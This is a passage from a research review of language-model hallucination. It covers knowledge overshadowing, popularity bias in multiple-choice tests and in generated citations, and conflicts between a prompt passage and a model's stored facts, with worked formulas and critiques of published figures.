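Removing B hardly changes the output, so the model is in effect answering the question without B. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, for example, the open model OLMo 7B named Fei-Fei Li but also two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of the male counterpart in its training text and none of the female one. The count probably missed some female mentions, since the model named Li, but the model may still have had little to retrieve.

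*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made the definition of overshadowing precise enough for controlled experiments. It uses two groups of true statements that share most of their words. Each group has its own distinguishing words and its own answer, and one group is more common in the training data. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains the rarer group's distinguishing words but the model gives the more common group's answer.

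In one example, a model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". Only the word "singer" distinguishes this prompt from one about a politician. The answer combines pieces of true statements into a false one, replacing a lesser-known singer with a very famous person.

The strength of the effect is

relative hallucination rate = share of rare prompts that get the common answer / share of common prompts that get the common answer.

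If a model names Kim Jong Un for 90% of prompts about a leader and 45% of prompts about a singer, the rate is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. Dividing by the 90% share adjusts for models that haven't learned even the common fact reliably.

The 2025 study also includes an attribution error that is nearly the reverse of the Karpathy case. When asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek V3 named Kaplan, an author of a better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the phrase "scaling laws" outweighing the rest of the title, though one answer can't establish the cause.

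### The law and the experiments behind it

Zhang and colleagues trained language models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens have no prior meaning, so the researchers could control exactly how often each pattern appeared and be sure that the data contained no false statements. They varied three quantities:

- relative popularity, the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, from 2 to 100
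- relative length, the number of shared and distinguishing tokens divided by the number of distinguishing ones, from 1 to 100 (7 in the singer example, counting words)
- model size, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

With the other two held constant, the relative hallucination rate R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity. For popularity P,

R = α × log(P / P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. The equations for length and size have the same form. If R is 0.40 when common statements outnumber rare ones by 10 to 1 and 0.60 at 100 to 1, every tenfold increase adds 0.20, and the law predicts 0.46 at 20 to 1.

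The researchers then used the fitted lines to predict errors in models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English, such as the times and places of events. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average, equivalent to predicting a rate of 54% when the true rate is 50%. They could not test the law this way on commercial models because the training data is private, and they acknowledge that nobody can count popular and rare knowledge precisely in natural text.

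Each figure from the 2024 experiments is a relative hallucination rate, and each column heading gives the ratio of common to rare statements.

| Training data and model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times of events, Pythia 410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Times of events, Llama 2 7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Random tokens, Pythia 160M | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
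| Random tokens, Pythia 2.8B | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| Random tokens, Llama 2 7B | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100% |

Popularity has a clear effect in every row, but the effect of model size is less certain because most of the large differences are between model families, which also differ in design and original training. Within the Pythia family, the average rate on random tokens rose only from 77.3% to 82.1% as the models grew about 18 times larger, and at 100 to 1 the largest model did slightly better than the smallest.

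Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as overgeneralisation, in which a model that learns a common pattern well also applies it to cases that differ by a word or two. They found that stronger weight decay, a standard way of making networks generalise better, increased the errors, which supports this explanation. They also derived a bound on the model's error for the common pattern, which tightens as that pattern becomes more frequent and longer. The bound fits the trend, but it covers only the common pattern and doesn't itself prove that the model must do worse on the rare one.

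Later work suggests that overshadowing can be a temporary stage in training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models on similar random data and measured the overshadowing rate after each pass through the data. The rate often climbed to nearly 100% and then fell to zero. Larger models began to make the errors sooner but also recovered faster, which complicates the claim that size makes overshadowing worse.

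Early in training, common statements account for most of the model's error, so training mainly improves those. Once the model has learned these, rare statements make up more of the remaining error, and the model begins to learn them too. As the rate fell, some attention heads started to attend strongly to the distinguishing token. Huang and colleagues think that pretrained models such as Llama 2 7B remain partly overshadowed because their data is too vast and varied for training to finish this correction. The two sets of results are still hard to reconcile, because the experiments behind the law also trained models until they converged.

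### Giving weight to the ignored words

If the model has stored the rarer fact, a change in how it chooses its output might recover it. Zhang and colleagues call their method CoDA, for contrastive decoding to amplify overshadowed knowledge. It removes one token of the prompt at a time and compares the model's output probabilities with and without it. If the likely answers stay much the same, the token is probably one that the model ignored. The method then scores each candidate answer by

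score = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the ignored token).

Suppose the model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 40% and a real singer 10% when the prompt includes "singer", and 50% and 1% when it doesn't. Using natural logarithms, Kim scores log(0.40 / 0.50) = −0.22 and the singer scores log(0.10 / 0.01) = 2.30, so the method picks the singer. It considers only candidates with at least 1% of the top candidate's probability. This cutoff stops it from promoting very unlikely words, but also prevents it from recovering an answer to which the model gave very little probability.

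On questions about the times of events, CoDA raised the accuracy of the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 41.4% to 65.0%, while prompting the model to reason step by step left accuracy at 40.4%. An earlier version of the method reduced the same model's error rate on questions about celebrities from 82.7% to 69.0%, according to Zhang and colleagues. Repeating the overlooked condition in the prompt left the error rate at 83.3%. The gains suggest that the models often had the rarer fact available, but even with the earlier version, the model still answered 69% of the celebrity questions incorrectly. The method helps less as the common pattern becomes more dominant.

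### Telling the explanations apart

Research on associations describes two different failures. In an associated hallucination, the answer depends too much on what the model links to the name. Overshadowing occurs when the words that should decide the answer, which may be the name itself, have too little influence on it. For example, when a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", the common sentence pattern overshadows her name, so the error is unassociated by Cheang and colleagues' definition.

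Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, put such cases on one scale. They measure how strongly part of a prompt is associated with an output by

association = log [p(output | prompt contains that part) / p(output)].

A phrase that raises a name's probability from 1% to 8% has an association of log 8, or about 2.1. The model makes an error when the combined associations for a wrong answer outweigh those for the right one. In OLMo 7B, a sentence saying that a singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely, because Elton John wrote songs for the film. The model is confidently wrong if one wrong association is much stronger than the right one. If every association is close to zero, as often happens with obscure people, the answer is largely random.

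Another possibility is recognition without retrieval, in which the name makes the model more likely to answer but supplies little of the content. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation.

| | Recognised name, fact not retrieved | Strong wrong association with the name | Overshadowed name or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition signal | Strong | Usually strong | Weak or strong |
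| Removing the name or condition | Affects whether the model answers more than what it says | Changes the answer | Changes little |
| Answers when asked repeatedly | Vary among plausible ones | Mostly the same | Mostly the common one |
| Where errors are most frequent | Half-known names | Well-known names | Rare facts worded like common ones |
| Most promising remedy | Declining | Checking an outside source | Giving more weight to the ignored words |

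For obscure names, the results from base models favour the explanation that models guess from the form of the question. Nearly all the wrong answers about the least popular people were unassociated with the person, and these people's names had weaker internal representations. Base models have little tendency to decline questions, so they could have answered without recognising the name.

Strong associations explain some errors about well-known names, but recognition without retrieval could explain more. Unassociated errors made up 34% of Llama's answers about the most popular people. The model presumably recognised many of these names, yet its answers depended on them less than correct answers typically do. It might recall many facts about a footballer, for instance, but none about the footballer's mother. The 34% is an upper limit on errors of this kind, because the strict cut-off puts some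 moderately associated errors in the group and nobody measured recognition directly.

The causal evidence for recognition is strongest in chat models, where steering the known-answer features made Claude 3.5 Haiku invent a paper for a researcher it had declined to answer about. In Wang and colleagues' work with invented biographies, however, a stronger association also weakened the tendency to decline. A recognition signal and an association may therefore both make a model more likely to answer.

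*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) distinguishes errors in which the model lacks the knowledge from errors in which it has the knowledge but a stronger competing association produces the wrong answer. The remedies for the two kinds differ. Detectors that change words in the prompt work particularly well on the second kind, but no family of detectors was best on every benchmark, so a single detector is unlikely to cover every case.

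Repeating Cheang and colleagues' blocking test on a chat model wouldn't settle the Karpathy case, because blocking attention to the name would also hide the recognition signal. The model might then decline to answer, which would change the output greatly even if the choice of paper never depended on Karpathy. A better test would compare only the relative probabilities of different paper titles, with and without access to the name. If the AlexNet paper kept its lead without the name, the request for a paper would be enough to explain the choice. If it lost its lead, something the model had stored about Karpathy, perhaps only his field, must have favoured it.

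## Whether fame itself attracts answers and attributions

A simpler explanation of substitution is that models favour famous names whatever the question is about, even when those names have no particular link to its subject. If so, models should make more errors when the wrong answer is more famous than the right one. Two studies gave models a choice between such answers, and audits of generated references show which works models name from memory.

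### Famous wrong answers in multiple-choice questions

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open models on 12,210 questions from four public collections. To build the test, called PopMCQ, they had GPT-4o propose 20 wrong answers for each question and scored each option's popularity from 0 to 1 by its Wikipedia page views. They then made six versions of each question with the same facts but different options.

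In the baseline version, the three wrong options were chosen at random. In the "popular trap" version, they were the three most popular candidates, all more popular than the right answer. The right answer to one question was Marie de' Medici (popularity 0.36), but the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois (popularity 1).

The main result comes from the same model in the popular trap on MuSiQue, a collection of multi-step questions. The correlation between answering correctly and the popularity of the chosen option was −0.89, and 66% of the model's answers were popular but wrong. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically prefer popular options.

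The test's design produces much of this correlation. Every wrong option in the popular trap is more popular than the right one, so a model that errs for any reason picks a more popular name. If the right answer had a popularity of 0.2 in every question and each wrong answer had a popularity of 1, a model that chose at random would show a correlation of −1 despite having no preference for famous names.

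Real popularity scores vary more than this, but we can still estimate what random errors would produce. If a is the model's accuracy, every wrong choice is more popular than every right choice, and no two choices tie, then

correlation = −√(3a(1 − a)).

DeepSeek-V2-Lite was right 31.1% of the time, which gives a correlation of −0.80. If all the wrong choices tie in popularity, it is −0.98. Some wrong options will be less popular than the right answers to other questions, which would move the correlation somewhat closer to zero. The table applies similar reasoning to the study's other measures.

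| Measure for DeepSeek-V2-Lite in the popular trap | Expected from random errors | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between correctness and popularity | −0.80 to −0.98 | −0.89 |
| Answers in the more popular half of the options | 46% to 69% | 66% |
| Average popularity of the chosen option minus that of the right one | about 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Errors that go to a more popular option | 100% | 100% |

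The range in the second row also depends on ties. Two of the three wrong options are in the more popular half, so random errors should land there two-thirds of the time, but if the wrong options tie, all three may count as being in that half. Ties or near-ties seem to have been common, because the wrong options this model chose had an average popularity of roughly 0.94. Across all 22 models, 93% to 96% of errors fell in the more popular half, and a preference for fame would probably have varied more between models.

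The estimate in the third row uses Falcon-7B's errors in place of random errors, because the model's accuracy was only 26.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its correlation was still −0.87. A model that always chose the most famous option would have got every question in the popular trap wrong, so Falcon-7B's score is a sign of guessing rather than attraction to fame.

The correlation also can't show whether larger models are less biased. Abdallah and colleagues found that it hardly changed within the Qwen2.5 family, although accuracy rose from 37.4% in the smallest model to 57.8% in the largest. But the formula gives −0.84 at the lower accuracy and −0.86 at the higher, so we would expect little change even if every error were random.

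### What accuracy shows

Accuracy is a better test, because if famous names attract models, making the wrong options more famous should lead to more errors. The table gives the average accuracy of the 22 models over the four collections.

| Version of the question | Wrong options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5% |
| Popular trap | The three most popular | 43.8% |
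| Gradient | Three levels of popularity, all above the right answer | 42.4% |
| Direct contest | The most popular and two of medium popularity | 40.1% |
| Reverse control | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3% |
| None of the above | The most popular and the two least popular | 14.5% |

The popular trap made almost no difference on average. On MuSiQue, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 45.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 41.0% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. On EntityQuestions, the largest collection, all 22 models did better than in the baseline, and their average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 51.0%.

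Abdallah and colleagues point out that some very famous wrong answers have little to do with the question, so they are easy to reject. This is plausible, but it means the popular trap changed both how famous the options were and how well they fitted the question. The easier options could hide a weak attraction to fame, though a strong one should still have lowered accuracy.

Some commercial models did do worse in the popular trap. On MuSiQue, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. These drops are the study's strongest evidence for the fame hypothesis, but the reported figures are inconsistent. Claude got 41.3% of the questions in the popular trap wrong, yet 50.5% of its answers were supposedly in the more popular half of the options. The second figure can't be higher than the first, because the right answer was always the least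 popular option. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-mini have the same problem.

The reverse control is also inconclusive. When the researchers couldn't find three wrong options less popular than the right answer, they used the baseline version instead. This must have happened often, because about half of the right answers in the two collections with the most obscure answers had a popularity below 0.1. On MuSiQue, models in the reverse control chose options that were slightly more popular on average than the right answers, which would be impossible if the right answer had always been the most popular option.

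Abdallah and colleagues also tried to rule out missing knowledge as the cause of the errors. They had five models answer the MuSiQue questions without options, then looked at each model's results on the popular-trap versions of the questions it had answered correctly. The models chose the right option only 52.0% of the time. But the researchers don't report the models' accuracy on the baseline versions of the same questions, so the errors may have had little to do with popularity. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.5% on the questions it had answered correctly without options and 33.6% on the whole set, so knowing the answer apparently made no difference to its choice. This suggests that it had trouble with the multiple-choice format.

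The clearest sign that fame attracts answers comes from the questions where "None of the above" was correct. In the study's summary, models chose that option 11% of the time on average, and the most popular name 34% of the time. If fame made no difference, each of the three names should have received about 30% of the answers. Models therefore slightly favored the famous name, though GPT-4o had also rated popular candidates as slightly more plausible. Most of the errors reflect a tendency to choose some name rather than none, which varied greatly between models. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B chose "None of the above" only 3.2% of the time, compared with 68.6% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

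### Correcting for popularity

Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction called PopDebias, which lowers the probability of popular options. Its main step is

adjusted score = model's probability × (1 − b × option's popularity / highest popularity).

Here b is an estimate of how strongly popularity is influencing the answer. In the study's worked example, b is about 0.73. The model assigns a probability of 40% to a wrong option with a popularity of 0.92, and 20% to the right option, which has a popularity of 0.35. After the correction, the wrong option scores 0.11 and the right option scores 0.14, so the right option is chosen.

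In the popular trap, the correction raised Falcon-7B's average accuracy over the four collections from 26.5% to 76.2%. The model had been close to guessing, so it can't have known the answers to three-quarters of the questions. The improvement came from the popularity scores, which reveal the answer because the least popular option is always correct in this test. That isn't guaranteed in ordinary use. Over all 22 models, the average gain was 31.9 percentage points in the popular trap, only 2.5 in the reverse control, and 7.2 in the baseline, where right answers also tended to be obscure.

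### Choosing between similar scientists

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a more controlled comparison because each question offers only two candidates, who have similar careers. The study started with 9,090 scientists on Wikipedia and kept the pairs with the most similar profiles. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, then added a condition that ruled out one of them. The resulting 2,925 questions are part of a test called TrapQA.

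One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Both fit the description, except that Einstein did receive the Nobel Prize.

Given only the two names, models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error rate, though it may have benefited because Gemini helped write the questions. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning had the highest. When the researchers put both profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight model settings made no errors. The models could therefore apply the condition when given the facts, but had difficulty retrieving those facts while making the choice.

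To check what the models knew, the researchers asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, for example whether Einstein had received the Nobel Prize in Physics. With little time for reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. Across the eight settings, this share ranged from 36% to 80%.

These shares probably overstate how often the models knew both facts, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Claude got exactly one of the two questions right in 667 cases. Suppose that each time it knew one fact and guessed the other. Since about half of such guesses should be right, it would also have guessed one answer in about 667 of the cases where it got both right. If it chose the wrong scientist as often in those cases as in the first 667, they would account for about 266 of the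 424 errors it made after answering both questions correctly. Even on this pessimistic estimate, the other 158 errors, 23% of its total, would come from failing to use known facts.

### A model based on frequency

The study explains these errors by how often different patterns occur in training data. In its mathematical model, a prompt z activates a key k, which is a cue such as one of the candidates' names. The key then brings up a task t, roughly the relation that the model uses to answer. The quantity π(k, t) is how common the combination was in training. If k\* and t\* lead to the right answer y\*, while kₛ and tₛ lead by a shortcut to the wrong answer yₛ, the main result is

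P(yₛ | z) / P(y\* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)] ≳ 1.

The left side is the odds of the wrong answer against the right one. On the right side, the first ratio is how much more common the shortcut was in training, and the second is how much more reliably it leads to its answer. If the shortcut was four times as common and both routes are equally reliable, the odds of the wrong answer are at least about 4 to 1. With only two possible answers, the model would be wrong about 80% of the time.

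The result depends on the strong assumption that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. This leaves the deciding condition out of the calculation, so the more common pattern unsurprisingly wins. The study also gives a looser version in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each route by up to a factor of B. The shortcut is then sure to dominate only if it was more than B² times as common. If B is 3, for example, the shortcut would have to be more than nine times as common.

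The theory resembles knowledge overshadowing, in which a common pattern leads a model to miss a condition that distinguishes the case. But the experiment tests the theory only indirectly, because the researchers couldn't measure how often the patterns occurred in the commercial models' training data.

### Errors are rarer when the wrong scientist is more famous

If the keys are the candidates' names, the simplest version of this theory predicts that models will tend to err towards the more common name. To test this, the researchers scored each scientist's fame by averaging standardised measures of their Wikipedia page's views, length and number of external links. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions.

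The results went the other way in all eight settings. The table gives the error rates for four of them.

| Model | Wrong scientist not more famous | Wrong scientist more famous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 41.3% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 3.5% | 1.8% |

One likely reason is that models know more about famous people, including facts that rule them out. The separate questions about each scientist support this. When a model got only one of the two wrong, it chose the wrong scientist more often if it had missed the fact that ruled that scientist out. GPT-5.2 with high thinking chose the wrong scientist in 46% of these cases, compared with 32% when it had missed the fact about the right scientist. A model that knows Einstein won the Nobel Prize can use that fact to reject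 him, but it may not know enough about an obscure chemist to do the same.

Fame could therefore make a name both more attractive and easier to rule out, and the comparison in the table shows only the combined effect. Attraction is better tested in the cases where the model got exactly one of the two facts right, because its knowledge there did not clearly point to either scientist. Claude with low thinking chose the more famous scientist in 44.7% of these cases. It was right about 60% of the time, and the right scientist was usually the less famous one, so we would expect about 48% if fame had no effect. The other settings ranged from 45.9% to 50.0%, and none showed a preference for the more famous name.

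All eight settings failed on the same ten questions. Five depended on where a scientist had studied, three on an award and two on a profession or office. This fits the study's explanation that learned associations cause the errors, though ten questions are too few to show which associations are most misleading.

Wikipedia is also an imperfect measure of fame. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, compared several popularity measures for rivers, natural disasters and car models. For disasters, the correlation between English and Chinese page views was only 0.16. They also found that less popular entities more often share a name with something else. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, for example. A study that matches names to pages automatically could give an obscure entity the popularity of a famous namesake. This matters more for the short answers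 in PopMCQ than for the scientists in TrapQA, who each have an identified page.

### Highly cited works in generated references

A multiple-choice question supplies the names, but a model writing a reference list has to produce them from memory, and fame affects which works it lists. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), Algaba and colleagues found in large experiments that generated reference lists strongly favour highly cited papers, recent work, short titles and prestigious venues. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) confirmed the preference for highly cited work by comparing the references that people and models chose for the same type of citation. The models' choices had between 1.3 and 4.5 times as many citations as the human ones. The ratio was 3.6 for GPT-5.1 and highest for a DeepSeek model.

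Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 of them against three scholarly databases. Among the references that the databases confirmed, the median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,133 across models. The typical median in these fields is 50 to 100.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the models' preference for famous work. Only real papers have citation counts, and models cite famous papers more accurately than obscure ones. If a model garbles a reference to an obscure paper, that paper is left out of the comparison, which makes the remaining references look more famous. Naser's prompts also asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, so highly cited papers often fit the request.

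A model can cite a famous paper correctly, and doing so may help it avoid a false reference. In Naser's audit, 11.4% of GPT-5-mini's references could not be confirmed in the databases, and its confirmed references had a median of 1,036 citations. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 56.8% could not be confirmed, and the median was 362. The audit covered only ten models, which differ in many ways, but if a preference for fame were the main cause of false references, we would expect the opposite pattern.

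Models also invent more references on less familiar topics. Naser describes an earlier study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, compared with 28% to 29% for less well-known disorders. In Naser's own audit, all ten models gave more unconfirmed references when asked for recent work than for foundational work, perhaps because recent papers appear less often in training data.

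The request also matters, because a list of papers requires names and titles. When Naser asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, they gave no formal references.

### Partial recall and invention

Many false references contain much true information. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, checked by hand 100 references from GPT-4.1 on 20 computer science topics. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. The prompt allowed the model to leave uncertain details blank but not to add any explanation.

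Accuracy rose with the number of citations. Niimi gave 2 points for a fully correct reference, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for an invented one. The more cited half of the references averaged 1.25 points and the other half averaged 0.73. Titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals, which usually required around 1,000 citations. Accuracy on the year of publication hardly improved. The sample is too small to fix these thresholds precisely, but the order makes sense, because people often mention a paper's title or first author without giving the rest of the reference.

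Naser also concluded that models distort real references more often than they invent new ones. Of the references the databases couldn't confirm, 58.3% were close enough to a real work that they were probably genuine, and another 31% resembled corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6% had no detectable resemblance to any work in the databases. However, a made-up title can resemble a real one by chance if it uses common words in the field, so resemblance doesn't prove that the model distorted the real title.

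The invented references also varied more between runs than the real ones. The databases confirmed 28.6% of the references that appeared in only one of three runs of the same prompt, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. If a strong but wrong association had produced most of the false references, the model should have repeated them. The variation fits guessing and partial recall better, although a model could build different false references around the same famous author.

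Naser's check can't measure one important error. It gave each reference a score out of 100,

match = 0.6 × title match + 0.2 × author match + 0.2 × year match,

and counted the reference as real if it scored at least 80. A paper with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores exactly 80. The audit would therefore accept a famous paper with the wrong author, as in the Karpathy case. Its estimates describe how often models invent works, and reveal little about how often they credit real works to the wrong people.

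### Which part of the attribution is familiar

False references could arise in several ways, and the part of a reference that is correct gives some indication of how it arose. The examples in the table come from Niimi's study.

| Pattern | Example | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Real author, invented title | Ian Goodfellow and colleagues credited with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" | The model recalls the authors and builds a title from the topic |
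| Real work, wrong authors | "Self-supervised Learning: Generative or Contrastive" credited to Zhou and others instead of Liu and others | The model recalls the title but not who wrote it |
| No matching work | A marketing paper credited to "Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora" | The model combines fragments that suit the format |

When a model cites an invented title under a real author's name, it produces a familiar name but not a work by that person. This error is the closest match to recognition without retrieval. Naser notes that an earlier audit by Walters and Wilder often found it in references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In these fabricated references, the familiar name has not necessarily replaced a less familiar one.

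The Goodfellow example shows that this can happen even with well-known work. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote two highly cited papers with almost identical titles, and other researchers wrote surveys with similar wording. The model seems to have combined these works. Niimi compares this to a memory network in which similar stored patterns merge into a false one. This is only an analogy, but it explains why a single famous work would be easy to recall while several on the same subject could make an error more likely.

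How to interpret wrong authors on a real paper depends on what the model was asked. Niimi asked for papers on a topic, so the model could recall a title and then fail to recall its authors. In the self-supervised learning example, it named five authors, none of whom wrote the paper. It may have guessed common surnames in the field, and nothing in the example suggests that it chose them for their fame. In another reference, the model correctly linked Noam Shazeer to a paper on "Switch Transformers", but it listed him first when the paper names him last, and it gave him the wrong co-authors.

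If the user names an author and asks for a paper, the model has to choose the paper rather than the author. Audits that ask only for papers on a topic can't measure how often the model then credits the named person with a paper they didn't write. To measure that, researchers would need to ask for papers by named people and check every author by hand.

References that match no known work depend least on fame. The marketing example combines author names, part of a title and a journal that seem to come from different real papers, with invented numbers to complete the format. It reflects some knowledge of the field but doesn't appear to be based on a particular author or work. This is close to a guess, although the fragments show that even a guess can draw on stored associations.

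### Misattributed quotations

Quotations are harder to interpret than references because people also misattribute them. Many people credit Albert Einstein with saying that insanity is doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results, although there is no good evidence that he said it. A model that also credits Einstein may be recalling its training text accurately. Fame would then help explain why people made the mistake, but the model's answer wouldn't show that the model itself is biased toward famous speakers.

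To separate a model's own errors from those it learned, researchers could choose sayings by little-known people and use a model with public training data, such as OLMo. They could count how often the data credits each saying to the right person and how often to someone famous, then compare those proportions with the model's answers. If the model named famous speakers more often than the data did, the training data's misattributions alone would not explain its errors. A model that credited remarks about physics to Einstein and remarks about war to Winston Churchill would be following associations with the subject, whereas a general preference for fame should produce the same few names for every subject.

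## When the text names one entity and memory supplies another

Familiarity may also matter when the prompt contains the answer and the model doesn't have to recall it. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

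This is a knowledge conflict, in which the prompt contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Germany is the right answer in reality, but the same behaviour causes errors when the passage is right and the model's knowledge is wrong or out of date.

### Replacing the answer in a passage

Longpre and colleagues automated this kind of test. They selected questions whose answer was a name, date or number, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another of the same type. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated

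memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers).

If a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions and the substitute to 50, the ratio is 20 / 70, or about 29%. The measure leaves out the 30 answers that match neither. For example, when a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

The main tests used Google's T5 model, fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage. The ratio was 27% for new questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data, but only 1.5% for those whose answers had not. For questions close to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

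The model therefore seems to have departed from the text mostly when it had learned a particular answer. But the researchers didn't check whether it could answer the questions without a passage. The 1.5% may be so low because the model never stored most of those facts.

To test the effect of popularity, the researchers replaced people's names with others at five levels of Wikipedia page views. On questions close to the training data, the model was more likely to adopt a popular substitute than an obscure one. Popularity made less difference on other questions.

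Training can greatly reduce this reliance on memory. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the fine-tuning data, the ratio fell from 27% to 2%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 9% in models trained to answer from several passages at once.

### How newer models respond

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave general-purpose models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the country's capital. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others and counted how often the names occurred in The Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. Models gave the true capital more often when the country's name was common in that text. Larger models gave it more often overall, and the increase began with the most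 commonly named countries.

The substitute's popularity had the opposite effect from that in the T5 tests. Models adopted a common city such as Beijing less often than a rare one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. One possible reason is that Beijing is strongly linked to China and so fits another country poorly, whereas a famous person may have no such link to a competing answer. The studies also differed in their models and measures of popularity. But a model that answers with a small country's true capital when the text says Beijing is giving the less famous city, which counts against a general bias toward famous names.

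In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the test on 31 open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral 3. Larger models still tended to rely more on memory. The effect of the country's frequency was clear in 17 models but absent in some of the larger Qwen3 models. The table gives the share of prompts on which a model gave the true capital despite the false statement.

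| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most common tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 11% | 75% |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 2% | 66% |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 25% | 24% |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, post-trained | 11% | 9% |

The post-trained Qwen3 14B almost never gave the true capital, so frequency could make little difference. The base version is a better test because it gave the true capital fairly often. It did so about equally often for rare and common countries. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 stored even rare capitals firmly because it was trained on so much text, about 36 trillion tokens. Their frequency scores also came from general word counts, which may not match Qwen3's training data.

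The wording of the prompt strongly affected the answer. With the standard question, the post-trained Qwen3 14B never gave the true capital in a sample of 2,000 prompts. When the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country, the model gave the true capital 71% of the time, and adding "Of course" at the start raised this to 95%. The country names and the model's stored facts were the same in each case, so neither recognition nor storage can explain these differences.

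Post-training also changed the balance, but the direction depended on the model family. The instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models gave the true capital 41 percentage points more often on average than their base versions, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models gave it 10 points less often than theirs.

All 31 models followed the text more often when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens supported the false claim. Across six kinds of fact, the share of answers that followed the text rose from 48% to 94% in Qwen3 32B, and from 44% to 75% in the 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Ministral 3. These recent open models therefore mostly follow a detailed passage even when it contradicts what they have stored. The study used raw text without the usual chat format and didn't include leading commercial models. Commercial models did well on the profiles in TrapQA, but those profiles didn't contradict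 what the models had stored.

Popularity may matter more when the prompt has already led the model to recall its stored answer, for example by asking for that answer before showing the text. In such cases, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that the odds of following the text fell by 31% to 40% with each one-unit increase in log-popularity. A 35% reduction would lower odds of 4 to 1 to 2.6 to 1, so the model would follow the text 72% of the time instead of 80%. The study argues that the main influence in these cases is how firmly the model has stored the fact.

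### Persuasion and susceptibility

The memorisation ratio counts final answers, so it misses smaller changes in probability. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures that use the model's probabilities for all possible answers. The persuasion score of a context is how far it moves those probabilities for a particular question about an entity:

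persuasion = sum over answers of p(answer | context, question) × log [p(answer | context, question) / p(answer | question)].

The susceptibility of the entity is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

susceptibility = sum over contexts of p(context) × persuasion of that context.

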